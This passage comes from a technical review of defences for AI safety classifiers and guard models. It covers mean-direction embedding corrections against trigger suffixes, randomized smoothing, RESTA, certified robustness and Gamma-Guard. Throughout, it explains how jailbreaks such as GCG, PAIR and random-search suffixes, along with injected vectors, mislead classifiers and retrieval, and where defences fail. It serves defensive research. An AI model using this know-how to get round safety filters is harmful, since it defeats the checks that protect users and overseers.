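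### A test on attacked safety classifiers

Liang and colleagues tested whether R1 protects safety classifiers against their trigger suffixes, which push text embeddings along the mean direction and lower the classifiers' AUC to near chance. They embedded texts with sentence-t5-base and trained the three heads described earlier on JailbreakBench, a benchmark of requests to chatbots. They trained each head both as an input guard, which judges prompts, and as an output guard, which judges responses, giving six classifiers. They attacked each classifier with one suffix that moves embeddings towards the mean direction and another that moves a text away from its own paraphrases, and compared the AUC with and without R1.

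R1 largely restored the AUC of the attacked classifiers, and Liang and colleagues describe the loss as eradicated in some cases. R1 also raised the AUC on clean data for all three heads, on both prompts and responses.

Replacing R1 with standardisation gave no significant protection and sometimes lowered the AUC. According to a caption in the paper, standardisation does provide a defence, but the caption contradicts the main text and the appendix, and its wording closely follows that used for R1.

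This is direct evidence that a detection-time correction can protect a safety classifier from typed attacks, although it covers only one embedding model, one benchmark and an attacker who chose the suffixes without taking the correction into account. Liang and colleagues call R1 training-free, and the embedding model indeed needs no training. They don't say whether they retrained the heads on corrected embeddings, but the setup and the higher clean AUC suggest they did.

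### What a suffix does to a typical embedding

Average similarities between texts give an estimate of how the attack and the corrections change a text's embedding vector. Under sentence-t5-base, ordinary texts have an average similarity of 0.71 to one another. Texts with one of the strongest suffixes appended have an average similarity of 0.79 to ordinary texts.

An ordinary embedding typically has a component of √0.71 = 0.843 along the mean direction. Since its length is 1, the remainder, which carries the meaning, has length √(1 − 0.71) = 0.54.

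An attacked text's average similarity to ordinary texts equals its component along the mean direction times the length of μ. That component is therefore 0.79/0.843 = 0.938, and the rest of the embedding, which carries the meaning, has length √(1 − 0.938²) = 0.35. The suffix turns the embedding by only about 12 degrees but shortens the part that carries the meaning by about a third.

R1 subtracts 0.843 from the component along the mean direction, leaving 0.095. The vector's length is now √(0.095² + 0.348²) = 0.361, and dividing by this length gives 0.26 along the mean direction and 0.96 for the meaning. R2 removes the component along the mean direction completely, leaving only the meaning.

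| Embedding | Along the mean direction | Part that carries the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary text after R1 or R2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attacked text | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Attacked text, mean subtracted but not rescaled | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Attacked text after R1 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| Attacked text after R2 | 0 | 1 |

The calculation assumes that the suffix shortens the part that carries the meaning without rotating it. R1 and R2 can restore this part's length but not its original direction. If the suffix rotated it by 45 degrees, R2 would still return a vector of length 1, but its component along the original direction would be only 0.71, or 0.5 at 60 degrees. A real suffix adds tokens with some meaning of their own, so some rotation is almost certain, and the averages of 0.71 and 0.79 don't show how much.

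### Why the rescaling matters

Subtracting a fixed vector from every embedding only changes the constant term of a linear head. Training can find that constant without the subtraction, so subtracting the mean does not by itself protect a retrained head. The same is true of a network with hidden layers, because its first layer also multiplies by weights and adds constants. Any protection from R1 must therefore come from the rescaling.

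An invented example shows how the shortening can defeat a classifier and how the rescaling repairs it. Suppose a head gives no weight to the mean direction, and the part that carries the meaning adds 6 to the total for a typical harmful prompt and 4 for a typical harmless one. With a constant of −5, the harmful prompt's total is 1 and the harmless prompt's is −1.

Adding a suffix to the harmful prompt shortens the part of the embedding that carries the meaning, and its contribution falls proportionally, from 6 to 3.9. The total falls to 3.9 − 5 = −1.1, slightly below that of the harmless prompt. Subtracting the mean leaves the contribution at 3.9. After R1, the part that carries the meaning is 96% as long as in a corrected ordinary text, so a retrained head working on the same scale would give a total of 5.8 − 5 = 0.8. After R2, the total would be 1 again.

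The shortening changes the verdict here because the two prompts have a lot in common. Both might be requests to a chatbot, for instance. This common part contributes 5 to each total, and the constant of −5 cancels it only at its normal length. If the contributions were 1 and −1 with no constant, the suffix would reduce the harmful prompt's total to 0.65 and the verdict would stay the same.

The explanation also assumes that only the harmful texts carry the suffix. If every text did, their contributions would shrink by about the same factor and the scores would keep their order, so the AUC would hardly change. An attacker has no reason to add a suffix to harmless prompts, and Liang and colleagues probably didn't add one either. They report AUCs as low as 0.16 for another embedding model, so the attacked harmful texts mostly scored below the harmless ones.

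Liang and colleagues also found that suffixes pushing embeddings the opposite way along the same line raised the AUC, which fits this explanation. These suffixes reduce the average similarity to 0.67, and by the same calculation, the part that carries the meaning lengthens to 0.61.

R2 has an additional effect on a linear head. Removing the component along μ̂ is equivalent to setting the head's weight in that direction to zero, because

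w·(x − (x·μ̂)μ̂) = (w − (w·μ̂)μ̂)·x.

Ordinary texts differ little along the mean direction, so training provides little evidence about how much weight a head should give it. A head may end up with a large weight there by accident, and the mistake may not show until someone attacks the classifier. R2 prevents this, but R1 doesn't, because an attacked text still has 0.26 of its length in that direction.

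### The signal-to-noise explanation

Liang and colleagues also explain the difference between R1 and standardisation using a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the part of the embedding at right angles to the mean direction, and the noise is an attacked text's excess along the mean direction. In the worked example, the ratio is 0.348/0.095, or about 3.7. R1 divides the signal and the noise by the same number, so the ratio stays the same. Standardisation divides by standard deviations, which are small along the mean direction because ordinary texts hardly differ there. The noise therefore grows more than the signal, and the ratio falls.

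This could explain why standardisation sometimes made things worse, but not why R1 helped. The ratio after R1 is the same as after subtraction alone, and subtraction alone gives a retrained linear head no protection. R1 does, however, increase the length of the signal from 0.35 to 0.96, which almost matches that of a corrected ordinary text.

The argument about standardisation is also only approximate. Standardisation divides each number in the embedding by its own standard deviation, but the mean direction is usually a mixture of many of these numbers, so how much the noise grows depends on that mixture. The argument fits whitening better, because whitening divides by the standard deviation along the directions in which the embeddings vary.

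The failure of standardisation has a simpler explanation. A linear head on the raw embeddings can produce the same output as one on standardised embeddings, by replacing each weight wᵢ with wᵢ/σᵢ and adjusting the constant. The first layer of a network can do the same. Unless the operator also rescales each vector to length 1, standardisation can therefore affect a retrained head only through the details of training, such as a penalty on large weights.

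### R1 and R2 on ordinary tasks

The correction may help in general, since AUC was also higher on clean data. Ren and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study of trigger suffixes, tested R1 and R2 on unattacked inputs from the Massive Multilingual Text Embedding Benchmark. They ran between 609 and 624 tasks for each of their 38 models.

For each model, they compared classification scores before and after R2 and counted a gain if the average increase was more than twice its standard error. Of the 38 models, 29 gained, none lost and nine showed no clear change. The gains were small, with R2 raising scores by between 0.13 and 0.76 percentage points for four models whose mean embedding had a length of 0.59 or more. R2 did better than R1 on classification in 23 of the 38 models.

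Results for retrieval, in which a system searches for relevant texts, were more mixed. With R2, 22 models improved and four got worse, and five models from the Snowflake family accounted for about 80% of the total effect. One of the four that got worse was sentence-t5-base, the model used in the attacked test.

Models with longer means benefited more. The correlation between the length of μ and the classification benefit, measured in standard errors, was 0.72 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.86). The geometry would lead us to expect this. When μ has length 0.85, the part that carries the meaning has length of only about 0.53 and rescaling nearly doubles it, whereas when μ has length 0.19, that part already has length 0.98 and rescaling barely changes it.

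However, the choice of models was biased in favour of R2. After seeing early signs that models with long means benefit more, Ren and colleagues favoured models with a mean of length 0.5 or more when adding to the set, and 34 of the final 38 are in this range. The 29 gains therefore don't show how often R2 would help a randomly chosen embedding model. Ren and colleagues disclose this and note that they haven't tested whether the length of the mean predicts R2's benefit on new models.

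A separate experiment compared nine treatments on five models: no correction, R1, R2, removal of the top one, two or three directions with All-but-the-Top, subtraction of the mean without rescaling, removal of a random direction, and whitening followed by rescaling to length 1. The table gives the average change in percentage points across all task types for five of these treatments.

| Model | Length of mean | Subtraction only | R1 | R2 | All-but-the-Top, one direction | Whitening |
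|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.07 | +0.59 | +0.62 | +0.56 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | −0.14 | +0.40 | +0.69 | +0.87 | −0.64 |
| bge-base-v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.04 | +0.22 | +0.23 | +0.26 | −1.79 |
| nomic-v1 | 0.59 | −0.01 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.70 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | 0.00 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.64 |

Whitening made every model worse, by 0.64 to 5.18 points, even though Ren and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 sentences. A small reference set therefore probably doesn't explain all of the losses that Forooghi and colleagues found. Removing a random direction changed almost nothing. On the two models with the longest mean vectors, removing two directions with All-but-the-Top was slightly better than R2, at +0.71 and +0.92.

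R2 and the one-direction version of All-but-the-Top scored within 0.18 points of each other on all five models, even though the extra direction that All-but-the-Top removes was nearly perpendicular to μ̂ in three of them. Ren and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes mainly from removing the mean, which both methods do.

The near-zero results for subtraction alone agree with the algebra for linear heads. They provide little evidence about tasks that compare texts by cosine similarity, because cosine similarity ignores length and so is the same for R1 and subtraction alone. R1's advantage in the table must come from tasks where length matters, such as those with a trained classifier.

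Some of the gains could also come from a smaller penalty on the head's weights. Many training programs penalise large weights to prevent overfitting. When rescaling nearly doubles the length of the centred vectors, as it does for e5-large-instruct, a head can reach the same scores with weights about half as large, and the usual squared penalty falls to about a quarter. Lowering the penalty's strength in the training settings would have much the same effect. A test could separate the two explanations by subtracting the mean and then multiplying all vectors by the same constant, but this wasn't among the nine treatments. The smaller penalty could also explain the gains on clean data in the JailbreakBench test.

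### Estimating the mean

Ren and colleagues expected R2 to do better than R1 because an operator can only estimate μ from a sample. Suppose the estimate points in the right direction but is 5% too long. R1 then subtracts too much from every embedding, while R2 is unaffected because it uses only the estimate's direction. More generally, they show that R2 cancels errors along the mean direction to a first approximation. Neither method removes errors at right angles to it.

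This can't account for much of the difference in their tests. With 100,000 sentences and a mean of length 0.84, the random error in the estimated mean has a length of only about 0.54/√100,000 = 0.002. A more likely reason is that texts differ in how far they lie along the mean direction, and R1 keeps these differences while R2 removes them. The reference texts may also have a different mean from the texts in a given task.

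This kind of mismatch can be large. Ren and colleagues recomputed the mean embedding of multilingual-e5-large-instruct under different conditions. Using ten languages instead of English alone rotated the mean by 13 degrees, and adding a retrieval instruction rotated it by 8 degrees. Adding a classification instruction rotated it by 30 degrees and increased its length from 0.85 to 0.93.

If an operator used the mean from plain text to correct embeddings made with that classification instruction, R2 would leave a shared component of length 0.93 × sin 30° ≈ 0.46. The part that carries the meaning would be only about 0.38 long, so most of the corrected vector would still be common to all texts. Ren and colleagues did not test R2 with a mean computed under the instruction. It is safer to compute μ with exactly the same instruction and type of text that the classifier will see. Liang and colleagues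 found that a little over 100 texts were enough to estimate the direction accurately.

### An attacked test in a search system

Neither of these studies tested R2 under attack. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later tested the operation in R1 against an attacker, but in a search system rather than a safety classifier. It studied databases that store texts as embeddings and return the ones closest to a user's query. The attacker inserts vectors near the centres of clusters of stored embeddings. Few real texts lie there, but a vector placed there is close to many queries at once.

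The attacker added vectors equal to 1% of the database. Without a defence, these made up between 53% and 77% of the top ten results on three datasets, using the embedding model Contriever. With R1, which the study calls centred L2 normalisation, the share fell sharply:

| Dataset | Malicious results, no defence | Malicious results, R1 | Recall, R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% | 1.7% | 58.7% |
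| MS MARCO | 54.9% | 12.3% | 76.7% |
| Natural Questions | 52.9% | 10.0% | 66.8% |

R1 also lowered recall, the share of correct results that the system returns, to between 59% and 77%. Li and colleagues apparently measured recall without the inserted vectors, since another defence has a recall of 86% on HotpotQA even though malicious results fill 83% of the top ten. R1 would then miss correct results even in ordinary searches. But if "correct" means the results that the uncorrected system would have returned, some of the replacements may be just as relevant.

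These figures don't show how well R1 would protect a classifier, because a classifier uses embeddings differently from a search system. The search ranks by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the vectors, so the rescaling has no effect. The subtraction does affect the search, because there is no trained head to compensate for it. A classifier with a retrained linear head can compensate for the subtraction, so only the rescaling matters there. The attacker also inserted vectors directly, which someone who can only type a prompt cannot do.

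## Adding noise to embeddings and taking a vote

Subtract-and-rescale and project-and-rescale work only if the operator knows in advance which direction an attack will use. Embedding smoothing doesn't require this. The operator adds different random noise to several copies of an embedding, runs the rest of the model on each copy and combines the outputs, usually by majority vote. If an attack has moved the embedding into a small region where the classifier errs, most of the noisy copies land outside that region and outvote the ones inside it.

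### The certified radius

Researchers first developed this method, called randomized smoothing, for image classifiers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a robustness guarantee for it. The method turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. For an input x, g returns the class that f returns most often for x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate.

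Suppose f returns the most common class with a probability of at least pA and every other class with a probability of at most pB, where pA is at least as large as pB. Then g returns the same class for every input that is closer to x than the certified radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. If a safety classifier blocks 90% of the noisy copies of a text and allows 10%, then R = (σ/2)(1.28 + 1.28) = 1.28σ. With only two classes, pB is 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

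The proof requires no assumptions about f. Among classifiers with the same pA, the easiest for a displacement δ to mislead is one with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. After the displacement, the correct class gets a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − |δ|/σ) of that classifier's votes, which stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). This radius therefore holds for every classifier with the same pA. Since f might be the worst one, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

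The radius is a distance in the space where the operator adds the noise, and the noise must be equally strong in every direction. The guarantee covers g, not f, and only ensures that the verdict is stable, not that it is correct. If g allows a harmful text by a large majority, that wrong verdict gets a large radius.

The operator can't calculate pA for a neural network and has to estimate it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for pA with 99.9% confidence, which took 110 seconds per photograph on the ImageNet benchmark. Small samples certify only a small radius, even when all n copies agree. The lower limit for pA is then 0.001^(1/n), which gives a radius of 0.003σ for 10 copies, 1.5σ for 100 and 3.8σ for 100,000. A verdict without a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the procedure gave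 no verdict for 12% of the photographs because the vote was too close.

### How much noise a text embedding would need

Under sentence-t5-base, the average similarities of 0.71 and 0.79 from the trigger-suffix example imply that a strong suffix moves an embedding of length 1 by about 0.21. To certify that distance with pA = 0.9, the operator needs σ = 0.21/1.28, or nearly 0.17. Because the embedding has 768 numbers, the noise has a length of about 0.17 × √768 ≈ 4.7. The noise is therefore more than four times as long as the embedding and turns it by about 78 degrees. Even if 100,000 copies voted unanimously, σ would have to be 0.055, and the noise would still be one and a half times as long as the embedding.

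Images tolerate noise better because they are much longer vectors. A 224-by-224-pixel photograph has about 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1. If a typical number is 0.5, noise with σ = 0.25 is half as long as the image. At that σ, Cohen and colleagues certified a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the ImageNet photographs, and the smoothed classifier classified 67% correctly.

Smoothing does not help a linear head. Cohen and colleagues show that a smoothed linear classifier gives the same verdicts as the original. The noise is as likely to raise the total z as to lower it, so most copies stay on the side where the embedding started. The certified radius R then equals the margin. The harmful prompt in the toy example had a margin of 0.22. With σ = 0.17, the head would block Φ(0.22/0.17) ≈ 90% of its noisy copies, and R = 0.17 × 1.28 ≈ 0.22. A different σ would change the share of copies blocked but not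 the radius, so the operator can calculate the radius from the margin formula without sampling.

This holds only if the noisy vectors go straight into the head. If the operator first scales them back to length 1, a head trained without noise can fail badly. For example, a head with 768 inputs and the toy values w·x = 2, |w| = 4.47 and b = −1 gives z = 1 without noise and blocks the prompt. The noisy vectors have a length of about 4.8, so rescaling shrinks the contribution of w·x from 2 to about 0.42 on average, while b stays at −1. The average z is then −0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so the head allows more than 99.9% of the noisy copies and the smoothing procedure certifies the wrong verdict.

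A head with hidden layers has a related problem, because it was trained on vectors of length 1 and nothing in that training determines what it does with vectors nearly five times as long. Cohen and colleagues point out that noisy and natural images hardly overlap at moderately high σ, so they train f on noisy inputs with the same σ. This training is difficult for text. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of ordinary text classifiers and found that the models barely learned when the noise was strong. They suggest training a large model with weak noise first (σ = 0.1, for example) and then fine-tuning it with stronger noise.

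A frozen toxicity head collapsed under simulated drift, but that test used only one noisy copy of each text. A vote over many copies averages out much of the noise, so the collapse is only an indirect warning about voting.

Even with training on noise, a harmful and a harmless text can both have the correct label and a certified radius of 0.21 only if their embeddings are at least 0.42 apart, because the two certified regions can't overlap. For embeddings of length 1, this means a cosine similarity of at most 0.91. Two typical texts under sentence-t5-base have a similarity of 0.71, so they are far enough apart, but a harmful request and a harmless one with nearly the same wording may well be too close.

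### RESTA: noise on the token embeddings of a generator

The best-known test of embedding smoothing against jailbreaks was on text generators. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) introduces Randomized Embedding Smoothing and Token Aggregation (RESTA), which protects the main model itself without a separate classifier or retraining.

The model looks up the token embeddings of the prompt as usual. RESTA then makes ten copies of this sequence and adds independent noise to every vector that comes from the user's text. It adds no noise to the system prompt or the chat template, since the attacker can't change them. The model processes each copy and produces a candidate for the next token of the answer. RESTA appends the most common candidate, without noise, to all ten copies and repeats the vote for the next token.

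The voting stops after 20 tokens, and the model writes the rest of the answer from the original, noise-free prompt and those 20 tokens. A model that begins by refusing, or by complying with "Sure, here is", usually continues that way, so Hase and colleagues protect only the beginning and save most of the computation.

They compared four kinds of noise. In the table, e is a token embedding, û is its direction (e divided by its length), z is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ, and z₁ is a single such number.

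| Noise | Noisy embedding | Typical length of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | e + z | σ√d |
| Hard directional | e + z₁û | σ |
| Soft directional | e + z with each number multiplied by the matching number in û | σ |
| Orthogonal | e + z − (z·û)û | σ√d |

Hard directional noise stretches or shrinks the vector along its own line. Hase and colleagues introduced it because the direction of an embedding may carry its meaning. But the noise reverses the direction if z₁ is negative and larger in magnitude than the vector's length. For a token embedding of length 1 and σ = 1, this happens in about 16% of draws.

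The values of σ are not comparable across the four kinds of noise. With isotropic or orthogonal noise, attack success on Vicuna-13B fell from nearly its undefended level to zero as σ rose from 0.01 to 0.04. A similar drop occurred as σ rose from 0.2 to 1.2 with hard directional noise and from 0.5 to 2.5 with soft directional noise. Much of this gap comes from the number of dimensions. Vicuna-13B's token embeddings have 5,120 numbers, so isotropic noise with σ = 0.04 has a length of about 2.9. Isotropic and orthogonal noise behave alike because random noise in so many dimensions is almost entirely perpendicular to the embedding.

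### What RESTA achieved

Hase and colleagues used stored attack prompts from JailbreakBench, generated with three methods. GCG appends an optimised and usually nonsensical suffix to the request. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request in natural language until the attack succeeds. RS combines a handwritten template with a suffix found by random search. They used 100 GCG, 82 PAIR and 100 RS prompts for Vicuna-13B, and 100 RS prompts for Llama-2-7B.

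Llama-3-70B judged whether each answer was safe. Two benchmarks measured whether the defense worsened answers to ordinary prompts. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4o compares the answers to 805 instructions with reference answers. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers to 541 prompts follow instructions such as a word count.

Hase and colleagues compared RESTA mainly with SmoothLLM, an older defence. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) had found that inserting 10% more characters into a GCG suffix, or changing a contiguous tenth of it, brought attack success below 1%. Their defence therefore changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a vote over the complete answers. Hase and colleagues also tested a hybrid that changes characters but votes token by token, as RESTA does.

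| Model and attack | Defence | Attack success | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GCG | None | 94% | 61.5 | 47.0 |
| Vicuna, GCG | SmoothLLM | 7% | 27.8 | 24.0 |
| Vicuna, GCG | Hybrid | 44% | 47.5 | 31.4 |
| Vicuna, GCG | RESTA, hard, σ = 0.8 | 9% | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Vicuna, GCG | RESTA, hard, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 50.3 | 27.5 |
| Vicuna, PAIR | None | 84.1% | 61.5 | 47.0 |
| Vicuna, PAIR | SmoothLLM | 65.8% | 27.8 | 24.0 |
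| Vicuna, PAIR | RESTA, hard, σ = 0.4 | 50% | 60.5 | 44.4 |
| Vicuna, PAIR | RESTA, hard, σ = 1.0 | 30.4% | 50.3 | 27.5 |
| Vicuna, RS | None | 96% | 61.5 | 47.0 |
| Vicuna, RS | RESTA, soft, σ = 1.5 | 44% | 59.2 | 34.8 |
| Llama-2, RS | None | 69% | 51.0 | 38.3 |
| Llama-2, RS | RESTA, orthogonal, σ = 0.05 | 0% | 48.9 | 36.8 |

On Vicuna, RESTA clearly beats SmoothLLM on the trade-off between blocking attacks and preserving the model's ability to follow instructions. Against GCG, RESTA with σ = 1.0 cut attack success from 94% to 2%, but the IFEval score also fell from 47 to 27.5. At σ = 0.8, 9% of the attacks still worked and IFEval was only slightly better, at 31.4.

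PAIR was harder to stop. At the noise level that nearly eliminated GCG, 30.4% of the PAIR prompts still succeeded. This is probably because a PAIR prompt persuades the model through its meaning rather than through a fragile string, and noise that preserves the meaning of ordinary prompts also preserves the meaning of PAIR prompts.

Hase and colleagues also tried a perplexity filter, a simpler defence that rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability. The filter would have been enough for GCG, since it caught all the GCG prompts and rejected fewer than 1% of the ordinary ones. It was useless against PAIR and RS, so the results for those two attacks better measure what embedding noise adds.

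The percentages are probably optimistic, for three reasons. The noise type and level differ between rows, but an operator would have to choose one setting before knowing which attack was coming. The judge saw only the answer and not the request, so a garbled or irrelevant answer counted as a success for the defence. Most importantly, the attack prompts were stored ones that their creators had optimised against models without RESTA, and nobody searched for new prompts that survive the noise.

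*Directional Embedding Smoothing for Robust Vision Language Models* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends the method to models that accept images by adding noise to the combined sequence of image and text embeddings and voting on every token of the answer. Hard directional noise roughly halved attack success on the benchmark JailbreakV-28K, from 50.1% to 25.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 56.3% to 28.5% for Gemma-3-4B, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Accuracy on the question set ScienceQA fell by only 2 to 3 percentage points. The best σ was 0.005 for LLaVA and 0.425 for Gemma, a factor of 85, so an operator would have to tune the noise for each model. Wang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

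### What a version for safety classifiers would look like

For a small head on a text embedding, the operator would run the embedding model once, add noise to its output many times, and take a vote among the head's predictions. Even 10,000 predictions would take little compute. But the head has to be trained on noisy embeddings, and it has to be nonlinear because smoothing a linear head changes nothing.

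For a guard model, the noise would be added to the token embeddings of the text under review, as in RESTA. Llama Guard gives its verdict in one token, so the operator needs only one round of voting instead of 20. Each noisy copy requires a full pass through the guard. Averaging the probability of "unsafe" over the copies would be better than counting votes, because ten votes allow only 11 different scores, which is far too coarse for setting a false positive rate of 1%.

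No published study appears to have tested either version on a safety classifier under attack. Hase and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on the stored prompts and answers, but without smoothing. It flagged 79 of 80 GCG attacks, all 179 RS attacks and 55 of 69 PAIR attacks. These counts appear to include only attacks that had worked on the original model. Repeating the test with smoothing would reveal little, because the attacks were aimed at Vicuna and Llama-2 and Llama Guard 3 already flagged most of them. A useful test would need prompts optimised to mislead the guard.

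RESTA may not work as well for classifiers as it does for generators. When noise makes a harmful request unintelligible, a generator refuses or gives an irrelevant answer, and both are safe. A classifier may instead give the request the harmless label the attacker wants.

Adding noise is also poorly suited to countering trigger suffixes. Random noise averages to zero, so the noisy copies scatter around the displaced embedding, not the original one. Smoothing can help if the displaced embedding is in a small region of misclassified embeddings. But if the suffix has moved it far across a fairly flat decision boundary, most of the copies will be on the wrong side too. Removing the mean direction at least acts on the displacement itself.

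### Why guarantees for words differ from guarantees for distances

An operator defending against typed attacks would want a guarantee that the verdict stays the same if someone changes up to, say, three words. A radius in embedding space can't easily provide this. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) note in *AdaptDel* that certificates in embedding space typically don't cover even one insertion, deletion or substitution. Adding Gaussian noise to token embeddings never changes the number of tokens, so a 20-token text and the same text with one extra token have no noisy copies in common, and the proof depends on such overlap. A single embedding of the whole text has a fixed number of dimensions, but one well-chosen word can still move it farther than any radius that is practical to certify.

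Deleting words at random creates the overlap. If the defence deletes each word with probability p and an attacker inserts r words, the deletions remove all the inserted words with probability p^r, leaving text with the same distribution as a noisy copy of the original. The classifier's share of "harmful" votes is therefore at least p^r × pA. With p = 0.9 and pA = 0.98, six insertions leave a share of at least 0.53 × 0.98 = 0.52, so the majority still votes "harmful". With seven, the lower bound falls to 0.47, which no longer guarantees a majority.

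This also shows why the guarantee suits long texts better. GCG-style attacks often use suffixes of 20 tokens. To outvote 20 insertions by this argument, the deletion rate p would have to be about 0.97, and a 15-word request would keep only half a word on average. Huang and colleagues therefore use higher deletion rates for longer texts. On reviews, spam and unreliable news, their two methods increased the average number of certified edits by over 50% compared with earlier methods, and their accuracy without an attack was at most 2% lower. They did not test safety classifiers.

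Other methods try to keep the text readable. *CluCERT* (2025) describes adding noise by masking random words and filling the gaps with words of similar meaning before the classifier votes. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) uses meaning-preserving rewrites as the noise for generators. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a scheme that damages the prompt and then repairs it, along with a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general. Like paraphrasing, these methods are not detection-time corrections, but researchers have tested the guarantees of word noise on safety classifiers, which is an advantage over embedding noise.

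### Guarantees for safety classifiers, and the threshold behind them

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, turned several language models into safety classifiers with a system prompt and smoothed them by replacing random tokens. On 50 harmful requests, the GPT-4o version's verdict was guaranteed to hold against an average of 2.02 token substitutions anywhere in the request. The average was 6.41 in a separate test with Llama-3-8B, which kept the first ten tokens fixed and added padding at the end. That guarantee covers substitutions in the rest of the request and the padding, but not an arbitrary six-token suffix.

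These figures depend heavily on an unusual voting rule, which is easiest to see when the noise masks tokens. Suppose each token is masked with probability β and the attacker changes d tokens. The noisy copies of the original and the altered text coincide only when all d tokens happen to be masked, which has probability β^d. In all other copies the attacker might win the vote. The share of "harmful" votes on the altered text is therefore at least

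pA − (1 − β^d),

which can't be more than β^d. With β = 0.1, a single changed token already reduces the guaranteed share to 10% at most, and two reduce it to 1%. A majority vote could guarantee nothing.

Chen and colleagues instead flag a text if the share of "harmful" votes reaches 0.000046, or about one in 21,700. With β = 0.1, this threshold allows up to four changed tokens, because 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 is still above it. With β = 0.25, as in the suffix test, it allows up to seven, and masking's average radius in that test was close to this maximum, at 6.57. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 in six configurations, the average radius fell to zero.

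Such a low threshold risks false alarms, because a harmless prompt is blocked if even a tiny fraction of its noisy copies produce something alarming. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts from the MTBench collection, but they say this doesn't give an independent estimate of the false positive rate. To certify each harmful request, they drew a million noisy copies of it, which no operator could do for live traffic.

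*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier certificate that relies on a similar rule. The defence erases the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens, and checks every version with a safety filter. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker has appended at most d tokens, one of the versions is the original request, so the defence works whenever the filter recognises that request as harmful. A majority vote over the same versions could not certify a suffix of d/2 tokens or more, because the filter might pass every version that still contains part of the suffix. As before, each harmless prompt has many chances to be flagged by mistake.

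The test closest to Gaussian smoothing of a safety classifier involves images. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) smoothed LLaVA-Guard, a guard model for images with text. They added Gaussian noise to the image, cleaned it with a denoising model, and replaced random tokens in the text. They tested this on 400 memes that the guard classifies as harmful only when given the image and caption together. On the 100 memes for which at least one method could certify some robustness, the average guarantee covered an image displacement of 3.76 together with one appended token. Without image changes, it covered about three appended tokens. Certifying one example took about 500 seconds on an H100 GPU.

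Delattre and colleagues use the same threshold of 0.000046, and here too it accounts for most of the guarantee. With a threshold τ in place of one half, the certified radius for images alone becomes

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

The threshold adds 3.91σ to the radius, since Φ⁻¹(0.000046) is −3.91. The average radius for images alone was 3.99, apparently at σ = 1.0. By this formula, the guard flagged only about half of the noisy copies of a typical example, so a majority vote would have given a radius close to zero.

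With the same rule, a text embedding would need less noise. With pA = 0.9, a radius of 0.21 would require σ = 0.04, and the noise would be only slightly longer than the embedding. For a linear head, however, blocking a text when a small minority of noisy copies cross the boundary is the same as moving the boundary by 3.91σ towards the harmless texts. The operator could therefore get an identical result without noise by lowering the score threshold.

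The number of word changes that a guarantee can usefully cover is also limited, because changing a few words can make a harmful request harmless. For each of their 50 requests, Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens could change before the request might lose its harmful meaning. The average was 2.12. A classifier certified for many more changes than that would have to block some harmless texts.

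## Training a small module to repair embeddings inside a guard model

Operators fix the rules for subtracting the mean and adding noise in advance, without seeing any attack. The alternative is to train a small network on attacked texts, so that training determines how it changes the vectors. The main test of this approach on safety classifiers is Gamma-Guard, in which Lv and colleagues insert such a network after a guard model's token embeddings.

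### What an attack changes inside Llama Guard

Lv and colleagues chose where to put the module based on their finding that an attack shifts Llama Guard's vectors at the embedding layer but changes the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" only after layer 27. They used texts from XSTest, a benchmark of harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them. The guard's attention was also more spread out in the attacked texts, with less of it on the key words.

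They conclude that a repair should act before layer 27, ideally at the embedding layer, but the evidence for this is weak. Token embeddings come from a fixed table, so every token the attacker leaves unchanged keeps the same vector. The gap at the embedding layer therefore shows only that the attacked texts contain different tokens, which is true of any typed attack. The late divergence could mean that the guard computes its verdict in the last few layers. The probabilities for original and attacked texts would then match until those layers, even if the attack had already changed the hidden states.

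### The three parts of Gamma-Guard

The first part is the embedding repair. It computes

Δ(x) = W₂ max(0, W₁x)

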